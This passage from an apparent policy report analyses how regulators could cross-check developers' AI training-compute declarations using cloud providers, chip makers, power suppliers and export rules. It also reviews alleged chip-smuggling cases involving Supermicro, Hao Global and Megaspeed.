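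Even without bribes, reporters may prefer one answer to another. Economists study this with models of "cheap talk", in which advisers face no direct penalty for lying and the listener can't verify what they say. In Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001), a decision-maker consults two fully informed but biased experts, one after the other. The experts never reveal everything, and consulting the second helps when their biases are opposed but adds nothing when both lean the same way.

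A developer near a threshold wants to report a low compute figure, and a cloud company that depends on the developer's business probably wants the same. The regulator would therefore learn more from someone who gains from a high figure, such as a competitor or an employee who could claim a whistleblower reward, than from the cloud company. That person might exaggerate, but the regulator would then have reports from people with opposing incentives.

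Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, show that two experts with the same bias can have reason to tell the truth when they report simultaneously, provided the decision-maker believes whichever report is less favourable to them. For compute, that means accepting the higher figure. Neither reporter can then lower the accepted figure alone, although they can still do it together. Even when both reporters are honest, the accepted figure tends to be too high, because it is the higher of two imprecise measurements. An early draft of Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (1999) argues that when only one quantity is in question, full honesty of this kind breaks down if there is even a small chance that the experts are wrong.

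The published version, Battaglini (2002), finds that the prospects improve when there are two or more quantities to report, because the listener can then rely on each expert only for matters on which that expert has no reason to mislead. In Ambrus and Takahashi's example of a government budget, one analyst wants more spent on education and another wants more spent on the military. The policymaker therefore uses the first analyst's report to set military spending and the second's to set education spending.

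Compute reporting offers few such neutral questions, because tokens, utilisation and the share of chip time spent on safety tests all feed into the same total, and the developer has a stake in each. The method can also fail when the quantities have limits, as Ambrus and Takahashi show. Their two analysts could send reports that together exceed the whole budget, and the policymaker would then have to decide how to interpret them. If the analysts' biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, no way of handling such conflicts makes both tell the truth. Compute has a similar limit, since the hours a cluster spends on training, testing and failed experiments can't add up to more than the hours available.

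Cheap-talk models understate a regulator's ability to secure honest reports, because a regulator can demand records and fine people for false statements. It can also commit in advance to how it will respond when reports disagree. Battaglini notes that honesty is much easier to secure if the listener can commit to a response to disagreement that is bad for everyone. An ordinary listener would have no reason to carry out the threat, but a statute could require a regulator to do so. For example, the law could presume that a model is over the threshold whenever two reports differ by more than a factor of three, until the parties explain the gap. If a cloud company's faulty meter caused the gap, an honest developer's model would be presumed over the threshold until then.

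### False alarms, blame and leaks

Suppose a regulator receives 100 pairs of reports a year, and five pairs contain a false figure. If its comparison flags 80% of the false pairs and 10% of the honest ones, it will open about 13 or 14 investigations, about 70% of them into honest developers. Allowing larger differences between reports would reduce false alarms but let dishonest developers misreport by more without being flagged. Only better measurement can reduce both problems, which is a reason to compare narrow quantities such as chip counts before comparing estimates of total FLOP.

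Adding reporters can also make each one less careful. Kofman and Lawarrée assume that supervision takes no effort, but checking training logs takes a lot. An auditor working alone might catch 90% of false figures. If two auditors rely on each other and each catches only 65%, together they catch about 88%, even if their misses are independent. When a false figure gets through, each can blame the other. The regulator should assign a named party in advance to check the original measurement, so that it is clear who was responsible if the figure was already false when the first certifier received it.

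Preventing collusion costs money even when everyone is honest. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) point out in *On the optimality of allowing collusion* that a principal who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones has to reward both for refusing bribes. Tolerating a little collusion may sometimes be cheaper, though a regulator would find that hard to defend in public.

The last drawback is the risk to developers' commercial secrets. These include the size of a model, the amount of training data and the length of a run, and a cloud company that learns them may be a competitor. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power in whoever holds it. They would limit verification to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. A regulator can also divide the information among the reporters, so that only the regulator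 needs to see both the chip-hours and the token count. The cloud company can report chip-hours without learning how large the model is, and an auditor can check the token count without learning how many chips the developer rented.

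## Who besides the developer could report, and what would each see?

Before a developer can train a model, other companies have to make the chips, build them into servers, ship them, house them and power them. Often another company owns the chips and rents them out. Each company keeps records for its own purposes, mostly billing. None of them can see a whole training run, but together they hold figures for most of the terms in the hardware estimate.

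### What a compute provider can see

The compute provider, the company that rents out the chips, sees the most. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that compute providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, as banks do when they check who their customers are and query suspicious payments. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the same comparison to banks' "know your customer" rules in 2023. Under the 2024 proposal, providers would keep records, check customers' claims about their work and sometimes refuse service to customers that broke the rules.

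The provider's coarsest data is the hardest to dispute. A customer that wants a large cluster has to tell the provider how many chips it needs, of what type and for how long. From this, the provider can calculate an upper limit on the customer's compute. For example, 500 H100s running continuously at their 8-bit peak for 100 days would perform 8.6 × 10^24 operations, so the customer could not have trained a model past the EU threshold on those chips alone. With 10,000 chips, the limit rises to 1.7 × 10^26, and the provider needs other data to tell whether the customer trained one large model, trained several small ones or ran a public chatbot.

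Some of that data is network traffic, which providers already monitor to keep their equipment running. Heim and colleagues judge that providers could probably use it to distinguish large-scale training from large-scale use of a finished model. In a large training run, the chips continually exchange updates, and little data enters or leaves the cluster. A public chatbot receives a steady flow of requests from outside, and a small group of chips can answer each one without involving the rest.

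Providers can also measure how busy each chip is. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) notes that existing tools can collect this data and that some providers already do. The data would help expose the developer in the earlier example, which reported its chip-hours truthfully but gave its utilisation as 27% instead of 40%. Some of the measured activity may not count towards utilisation, because developers sometimes repeat calculations to save memory. But repeating the whole forward pass raises the operations per parameter only by a third, from six to eight, which is too little to explain the gap in that example, where the true utilisation was almost 50% higher than the reported figure.

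The provider doesn't see the customer's code or data, the size of the model, or the number of training tokens. Heim and colleagues say that providers cannot currently check such details without looking at the customer's files. The provider also can't tell which model benefited from the work. A failed experiment and a successful training run may look identical from the network.

Customer identification helps a regulator add up what one company did through several accounts. President Biden's 2023 order asked for identity checks only on foreign customers. Heim and colleagues would also check domestic customers, but only those who use enough compute to train a leading model.

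Heim and colleagues sketch a procedure in which the developer tells the compute provider what it is doing, such as training several small models, and the provider checks whether the usage fits. The provider should send its own figures to the regulator before hearing the developer's account, so that its check stays independent. Heim and colleagues also suggest that a provider could withhold chips until the developer proves that it has notified the government of a large run. A developer planning an undeclared run would then have to deceive its provider before the run began.

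A regulator should put more trust in a provider's chip-hours than in its description of the work. If a provider understates chip-hours to protect a customer, its report will conflict with its invoices, accounts and tax returns. Calling a training run "customer service" creates no such conflict, because the bill is the same.

### One firm, foreign sites and customers' secrets

The most serious difficulty is that the provider and the developer may be the same company. Google and Meta run their own data centres, and other leading developers have close partnerships with their cloud suppliers. Heim and colleagues reply that the same duties should apply to internal use, so that a company can't escape them by saying it has no "customer". This would close the legal gap, but the regulator would still receive both reports from one company. The data-centre division's records for sharing out costs between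 departments may be useful to an auditor, because they weren't made for the regulator. For an independent second report, the regulator would have to go to a company outside the group, such as the chip maker or the electricity supplier.

Geography is another obstacle, because the AI Office has no power to inspect a data centre in Texas. Heim and colleagues concede that their scheme needs many countries to adopt it, since developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. They add that reporting duties could cost American cloud companies business abroad, including government contracts.

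Without a treaty, a regulator could still require every developer that sells in its market to have its compute provider send the regulator a signed statement directly, even if the provider is in another country. A developer would lose access to the market if the statement never arrived, but a foreign provider might face no penalty for sending a false one.

Customers may also object that the provider would pass on their secrets. Heim and colleagues answer that the duties would fall on a handful of corporations whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect people far more than companies. They would also let providers keep detailed records to themselves until a regulator had legal grounds to ask for them. This is a good answer for chip-hours, which reveal little about a model, but a weaker one for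 minute-by-minute chip activity, from which a competitor might learn something about the model's design.

### Splitting a run across accounts and providers

Banks must report large cash transactions, so money launderers break them into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. Seferis and Fist examine the equivalent for compute. A developer could train a model in stages, switching accounts or providers before each stage gets large enough to report. It could also train on several clusters at once, each under a different account, and combine the results from time to time. Or it could disguise training as other work, such as a weather simulation.

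Splitting a run into stages is the easiest of these, because the training itself hardly changes. But the developer has to move the partly trained model from one account to another, which means transferring at least 400 gigabytes for a model with 200 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. This leaves traces, because providers record how much data enters and leaves. Seferis and Fist list this traffic among the data a detector would need.

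A lower reporting threshold for individual jobs also makes it harder to hide a run by splitting it. If providers report only jobs above 10^25 FLOP, a developer can hide a run of 1.4 × 10^25 by cutting it in half. If they report every job above 10^23, the developer has to split the run into at least 140 pieces, in accounts that the identity checks don't connect.

Training on distant clusters at the same time is harder because the clusters have to exchange updates over slower connections. The experiments that Seferis and Fist cite reduced this communication about 500-fold. But the models had at most a billion parameters and were trained on four servers with eight H100s each, while Meta used up to 16,384 chips for Llama 3.1 405B. Seferis and Fist say it is unknown whether the approach would work for the largest models.

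Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting compute structuring, in which a developer divides a run among providers, is "probably both feasible and practical". Their conclusion rests on several assumptions, including the political one that providers will share reports of large jobs with each other or with a central body, using common identifiers for customers. Without this sharing, no one would see more than one piece of a divided run. Seferis and Fist say it exists only in part.

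They also assume that fewer than ten companies can host a frontier run. That may hold for the largest models but not near the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, which about 2,900 H100s at 40% utilisation can reach in 100 days. Many more companies can supply a cluster of that size, and the central body would need reports from all of them.

Their standard of success is lower than a regulator's might be. They expect only to slow hidden training, not to make it impossible. They assume a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, and they count it as a success if avoiding detection would stretch training to three years or more, by which time other models would have moved ahead. This makes sense if the aim is to gain time to respond to dangerous new abilities, but a regulator that wants notice of every model above a fixed threshold would still have missed the hidden one.

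### Chip makers, landlords, power companies and governments

The other possible reporters each see less than the compute provider, but some of them have less reason to protect the developer.

| Reporter | What its records show | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | Chip-hours, customer's identity, network traffic, sometimes chip activity | Model size, training data, which model benefited |
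| Chip maker | Number and type of chips sold, serial numbers, first buyer | Later resale, and use unless the operator shares data |
| Server seller | Which chips went into which servers, delivery address | Anything after delivery |
| Data-centre landlord | Tenant, floor space, number of racks, power used | Who uses the tenant's machines, and for what |
| Power supplier | Electricity delivered to the site, hour by hour | How much each machine used, power generated on site |
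| Importing state | Declared imports, importer's name | Undeclared imports, and the chips' later use |

A chip maker has little to gain by misreporting the size of a training run, since it has already been paid, but it does have reason to defend its sales. In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that the United States and Singapore were investigating over suspected diversion of chips to China. Huang said that Nvidia had counted all its chips there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The count may well be right, but Nvidia sold the chips and so has a stake in the result. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

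A server seller's delivery records can show where a chip went after it left the factory, but the seller's staff may profit from a forbidden sale, as US prosecutors allege in a case involving people associated with the server company Supermicro.

Data-centre landlords often know the least about the work done in their buildings. These "colocation" companies provide space, power and cooling to tenants that bring their own servers. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a Johor data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. If that is right, YTL was the landlord, Speedmatrix the tenant and Alibaba the end user, so YTL could have given a truthful report that named only Speedmatrix.

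A landlord wants to keep its tenants but may not depend on any one of them. Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended its contract in April 2026 and gave the 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud company.

The power supplier comes closest to a disinterested reporter. It charges the same for electricity whether or not a training run crosses the reporting threshold, and it loses money if its meter reads low. But the meter covers a whole site, so the supplier can't distinguish one tenant's training run from another tenant's web servers.

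An importing state has customs records and can inspect, but it may not want to drive away investors. Data centres made up 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved between January and September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). To counter this reluctance, the United States is threatening import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion of its export rules.

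### Finding a cluster that nobody declared

These records could also help a regulator find a cluster that nobody has declared. The regulator could subtract the number of chips in known data centres from the number sold. If 10,000 chips remain, they may be in a hidden cluster, but they may also be in storage, broken or spread among hundreds of small buyers. Serial numbers would help narrow the search, because an inspector who finds a missing chip can trace it back to the first buyer.

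Heim and colleagues point out that the EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use. That much power can run about 390 H100s and their servers, which would need about two years to perform 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. Any single site in the EU that could complete such a run sooner should therefore already be reporting. But many ordinary data centres should be too, and the energy figures alone don't show which ones contain AI chips.

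Satellite images can show new buildings, cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. How much they help depends on the size of the cluster. Allowing 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and the cooling, a 100-day run at 40% utilisation would need roughly:

| Training compute | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 41 megawatts |
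| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 410 megawatts |

A 410-megawatt site is hard to hide from a satellite, but satellite images would be of little use for runs just above the EU threshold, because a 4-megawatt cluster can fit into part of an existing data centre without changing its appearance. Newer chips do more work per watt, which makes small clusters even harder to spot. Even at a large site, an image can't show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. The regulator would have to combine the sources, for instance by asking the power company who pays the bill for a large new site that appears in no chip maker's sales records.

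### The US export rule of November 2026

The United States now has a reporting chain that runs through several of these parties, although its purpose is to control exports. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November. The bureau had earlier proposed quarterly reports from AI developers. Companies based in China could not freely buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. According to the BIS (2026) announcement, the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions this way.

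An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo have, or will have, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" at a foreign data centre. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. Access to 758 H100s would exceed the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

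The rule requires the exporter to obtain evidence of the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter is presumed to know of a forbidden use unless it can resolve the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers data centres whose customers are based outside restricted countries but train models for a company in one.

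This certification is layered, so if a customer conceals its owner, the data centre and the exporter may both pass on the same false answer. But the presumption deals well with missing records, because a data centre that deletes its logs may be unable to get chips. A compute regulator could similarly presume that a run is over the threshold if the provider's usage records are missing.

The rule also adds together the capacity of linked data centres, including sites connected only by a network, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the compute they allocate to each group of related customers across all linked sites. A regulator of training runs would want the same record.

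A separate part of the rule creates a partial register of sales. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States. The exporter or whoever else transfers the chips, not the recipient, must report those exempt shipments to BIS every month (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The reports must name the parties, their ultimate parents and any further end users, and give the product, quantity, processing performance and date (National Law Review, 2026).

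A regulator can't work out from this how much compute a developer used to train a model. The 12 million limit applies to the speed of a group of chips, not to the total work they do. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would need about 386 days to perform 10^25 operations. The rule also doesn't cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them, so it doesn't apply to an American developer training in an American data centre.

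### Nvidia's tracking tool and Malaysia's planned law

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a monitoring service for data centres that use its chips. According to Nvidia's introduction to the tool, the operator installs a small program on its machines that sends readings on power, temperature, utilisation and faults to an online service. On newer chips, the service also checks a signed statement from the hardware that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. It can't do this for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that the software estimates a chip's location from how long messages take to reach Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as locating a computer by its internet address.

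On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia said it would also keep visiting customers' sites to check that the chips were still there. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for operators that do not comply.

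Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. The operator therefore controls the software that reports on it, although the signed statement makes some false reports harder to produce. The utilisation readings would be more useful for checking a training declaration, but Nvidia has announced no plan to give them to AI regulators. The new requirement also does not cover American cloud companies.

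Malaysia is preparing a law that would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import, according to the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) links the plan to renewed scrutiny of whether companies use the country to get around US chip restrictions. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that 55 of 117 approved data-centre projects have started operating. The Straits Times reports that the government expects to introduce the bill in 2027 and that the duty to disclose would cover only chips subject to US export controls. A cluster of other chips could therefore train a model without appearing in the chip count.

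The two disclosures would be a rough check on each other. If an operator imports 10,000 H100s and its site draws only 2 megawatts, most of the chips are idle or somewhere else. The check can't detect small losses, because a chip's power use varies with its workload. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* raises this objection and adds that a lack of physical audits could undermine the plan. The minister has not said whether operators would have to give models and serial numbers. Without them, an inspector could not tell whether the chips on site were the ones on the import form.

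The trade ministry doesn't yet have details of the data centres' customers in China. An analyst told The Straits Times that operators had never had to disclose their customers, and that most had signed confidentiality agreements with them. Even a complete customer list wouldn't show what models the customers had trained.

### Reconciling the records of one cluster

No regulator yet has all these records for one training run, but a hypothetical case shows how a regulator could combine them. A developer rents H100s from an unrelated compute provider for 100 days, or 2,400 hours, and tells the regulator that its training run stayed below 10^25 FLOP. The regulator collects the other reports before anyone has seen the developer's report.

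| Record | Source | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold to the site | Chip maker and server seller | 8,192 |
| Chips installed | Inspector's count | 8,000 |
| Chip-hours available | 8,000 chips × 2,400 hours | 19.2 million |
| Chip-hours billed to the developer | Compute provider | 14.4 million |
| Chip-hours billed to other customers | Compute provider | 4.0 million |
| Chip-hours lost to repairs and idle time | Compute provider | 0.8 million |
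| Chip-hours declared for the training run | Developer | 6.0 million |
| Chip-hours declared for other work | Developer | 4.8 million |

The regulator starts with the chip count. The site received 192 more chips than the inspector counted in the servers. The inspector finds the other 192 in a storeroom, and their serial numbers match the sales records.

The provider billed 14.4 million hours to the developer and 4.0 million to others, and lost 0.8 million. The total also matches the 19.2 million hours that 8,000 chips could supply. Adding up all the uses of a set of chips this way is called compute accounting.

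The developer has declared a total of 10.8 million chip-hours, but the provider billed it for 14.4 million, leaving 3.6 million unaccounted for. The developer might have left reserved chips idle, since cloud customers often pay for reserved time whether or not they use it. The regulator therefore asks the provider to break down the bill by date and account.

All of the missing hours belong to one account, which used 3,000 chips for the last 50 days. The provider's identity checks show that the account holder is a subsidiary of the developer. The site's electricity use did not fall in those weeks, so the chips were not idle, and they exchanged data constantly, as chips do in training. The day before the account became active, about 400 gigabytes of data, roughly the size of a model with 200 billion parameters, moved into it from the developer's main account.

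The regulator can now ask the developer a specific question, and the developer admits that the subsidiary continued training the same model. At 40% utilisation, the declared 6.0 million hours come to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the subsidiary's 3.6 million hours brings the total to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer should have notified the Commission. The person who prepared the declaration had counted only the jobs in the main account. The regulator can't tell from the provider's records whether that person made a mistake or followed an instruction.

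The provider could have tried to help by leaving the subsidiary's hours out of its report. It would then have had to explain why 4.4 million chip-hours, 23% of the total, had gone unused while the electricity meter showed the site running at almost full load. It could instead have moved the hours to another customer's bill, but that customer's records might not have matched the bill.

The developer could have misled the regulator more safely by declaring all 14.4 million hours and describing the subsidiary's 3.6 million as an excluded failed experiment. Every total would have matched, and the network data would not have contradicted that description. Someone would have had to examine the developer's files or question the people who did the work to find out the truth.

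## How have intermediaries falsified records about AI chips?

In the hypothetical case of the 8,000 chips, the regulator caught the false declaration because the server seller and the compute provider had kept accurate records. Real intermediaries sometimes falsify theirs. In one case, US prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker helped a customer deceive Supermicro's compliance staff about the location of a large stock of AI servers, and later tried to deceive a US official about it too. The broker has pleaded guilty, and the co-founder denies the charges.

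### The alleged route to China

On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro who sat on its board and ran business development; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, its Taiwan manager; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. Supermicro builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and exporting the servers in this case to China requires a US licence. The indictment refers to Supermicro only as a US manufacturer, and the company is not a defendant.

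The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro shipped the servers through Taiwan to the buyer, which then had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, though prosecutors do not say that every server reached China. They allege that the group diverted at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the buyer was Supermicro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with purchases of $99.7 million. If these figures are right, the group diverted about five times that amount in a few weeks.

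Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The four counts were conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The plea establishes Sun's guilt on those counts, but it doesn't prove the case against Liaw, whose trial is due in March 2027, or Chang, who has not appeared in court. Most of the detail below therefore remains an allegation.

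### Four checks

Supermicro's staff had to approve each allocation of servers before releasing them, and they relied on documents stating that the buyer was the end user. Prosecutors allege that the defendants and the buyer's executives wrote false versions of these documents. The approval failed because the people who wanted the servers also supplied the evidence that the buyer was eligible.

As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account based on the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases, which made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. If that is true, the team asked the right question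 but had to rely on the buyer for the answer, and a senior executive with an interest in the sales could work against its decisions. Holds offer little protection unless someone outside sales decides when to lift them.

The audits depended on what the auditors saw, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* reports an allegation that one auditor skipped the visit and was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that the buyer paid for. Sun supplied photos and videos of the servers instead. The entertainment resembles the hidden, non-cash reward in Tirole's theory of collusion.

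The Justice Department alleges that the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas, where the buyer was supposedly storing its purchases. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by Supermicro in August 2025, after the real servers had gone to China. Even an honest auditor who walked through and counted the machines would have found the expected number.

The fourth check came from the US Commerce Department, which sends officers abroad to see whether exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. According to the indictment, Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas before a visit in December 2025. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, attached stickers to the replicas and their boxes, and packed everything in Supermicro's packaging. Sun then allegedly made false statements to the officer.

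Singh, Freifeld and Nellis report for Reuters that workers moved the stickers from the real servers to the replicas, but the Justice Department's account mentions only the boxes and the replicas. Wherever the stickers came from, an officer who compared them with Supermicro's sales records could have found matching numbers, because stickers can be moved or copied.

It is less clear that this last deception worked. The Justice Department calls it an attempt to pass the inspection, and the indictment followed about three months later, so investigators may already have had doubts. Supermicro's chief executive wrote in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) that the scheme had deceived both federal authorities and the company's compliance team. Liang had a reason to say this, since the company's failure is easier to excuse if the scheme also fooled the government.

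### Two reviews by the board

Supermicro's directors also investigated its exports twice. In 2024, after the accounting firm EY resigned mid-audit, a board member led a review of 11 export transactions, which found no evidence that anyone had evaded export controls. The alleged scheme was already under way by then, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026).

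Eleven transactions is a small sample. If one export transaction in 20 had involved diverted servers, a random sample of 11 would have had a 57% chance of including none of them. Even if the sample had included one, the reviewers would have learned little from it if they had only the buyer's documents.

The second review followed the indictment and covered the transactions in the case and those of a selection of other customers. Supermicro (2026) announced in August that the review had found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the scheme. This finding does not cover Liaw, who had left by then. The review also found that Supermicro had not sold controlled products directly to known restricted parties, which would be true even if every allegation were proved, because the direct customer was in Southeast Asia. The company dismissed some staff for breaking its policies.

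### Which records would have disagreed?

The buyer, the manufacturer's compliance team, its auditor and the US government nominally made up four levels. The company and the government had separate staff, budgets and incentives, but all four levels relied on evidence from the buyer or the defendants. The same replicas allegedly served for both the August audit and the December inspection. Because this was a common-cause failure, sending a fifth inspector to the same warehouse would not have fixed it.

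Other records existed, or could have existed, that the buyer had less power to falsify.

| Check | Evidence it used | A more independent record |
|---|---|---|
| Order approval | Documents naming the buyer as end user | Bank records of who funded the purchases |
| Compliance review | Leases for data-centre space | The landlord's own records and the site's electricity bills |
| Manufacturer's audit | Photos, videos and a count of machines | The response of servers that the auditor chose and switched on |
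| US inspection | Labelled boxes and the broker's statements | The same test, plus freight and customs records |

The easiest test would have been to switch on a few machines. If only a tenth of the servers in a warehouse are replicas, a random sample of 30 includes at least one replica 96% of the time. The inspector has to choose the sample, because a host with a few real servers would otherwise offer those.

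A signal from the running chips, as in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, could do the same job without a visit, but only for servers that are supposed to be running. The buyer claimed that these servers were in storage, and a boxed server sends no signal whether or not it is in Southeast Asia. A regulator could address that excuse by requiring owners to register stored chips and switch them on for a test when asked.

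The electricity supplier's records would have been useless for the warehouse for the same reason, since stored servers draw no power, but they could have exposed the false leases. At an assumed price of $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $2.5 billion buys about 50,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, those chips would need about 70 megawatts. Few buildings have that much spare capacity, and Supermicro could have bypassed the buyer and asked the landlord whether the space existed.

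Customs records in the country where the buyer operated should show large shipments leaving for China, but a smuggler who uses unmarked boxes will probably also lie on the customs form. China could compare that form with what arrived, but it has no reason to help enforce American export controls.

The chip maker is another possible source. Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. It has to recognise these systems to apply that policy, so a request for help from China could reveal a serial number that was supposed to be in a warehouse elsewhere. A shareholder complaint against Supermicro quotes a former employee who alleges that an executive emailed Nvidia to ask it to release chips with serial numbers linked to diverted ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive’s wife knew about illicit*, Supermicro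 says this executive did not manage its relationship with Nvidia. If the emails exist, Nvidia has copies that neither Supermicro nor the buyer can alter.

The Justice Department's announcement does not identify what first alerted investigators. The evidence it describes includes surveillance footage of Sun and the other broker working on the replicas, and encrypted messages among the participants about quantities, destinations in China and ways to hide the scheme. None of this was in the reports the buyer sent up the chain. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese organisations had obtained banned Nvidia chips in servers from Supermicro and other makers. Reuters did not trace the chips to this buyer, but its report was a warning that banned chips were reaching China before the $510 million worth of shipments in spring 2025.

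### Texas and Taiwan

The evidence of falsified paperwork is firmer in a Texas case, where Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas' *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and the recipients. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* adds that Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the products could not leave the country without a licence. The supplier had this signed assurance, but it did not prevent the smuggling.

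Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China, which is hard to reconcile with a sale to a buyer outside China. A bank can see such a payment even when the shipping form is false.

Prosecutors charged two other men in related schemes. One allegedly hired workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". The other allegedly helped recruit inspectors for the mislabelled chips and told them not to reveal that the goods were going to China. In May 2025, an undercover agent at a New Jersey warehouse watched the relabelling, which no later inspection of the boxes could have shown. Federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day.

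Taiwan is conducting its own investigations and detained four Supermicro employees for questioning in July 2026, Gerut reports. Soon after Supermicro announced the results of its second review in August, Taiwan indicted nine people over the smuggling of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. These charges, which are also unproven, concern a different product from the American indictment, which covers H100, H200 and B200 chips.

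### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, is still in dispute. It reportedly bought $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026, allegedly for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that served Chinese customers. Megaspeed denies taking part in illicit chip trading and says inspections by US officials, Malaysian officials and Nvidia found no wrongdoing, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*. Malaysia's trade ministry says it has not cleared the company.

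In February 2025, Singapore's police began investigating whether servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia had then gone elsewhere, contrary to what the exporting companies had declared. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains that the police could not rely on the declarations alone and needed records from the countries where the servers originated and ended up. The government asked the United States for help in obtaining information from Supermicro, which had supplied some of the servers under investigation, and complains that it received little. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that Supermicro says it has been responsive.

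The police concluded in February 2026 that they had too little evidence to establish that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations, but they warned her for giving the police inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating the company and six other people. The US Commerce Department moved on 23 November to put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, so exporters need extra licences to supply them and will probably be refused. According to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, the department cited a risk of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof.

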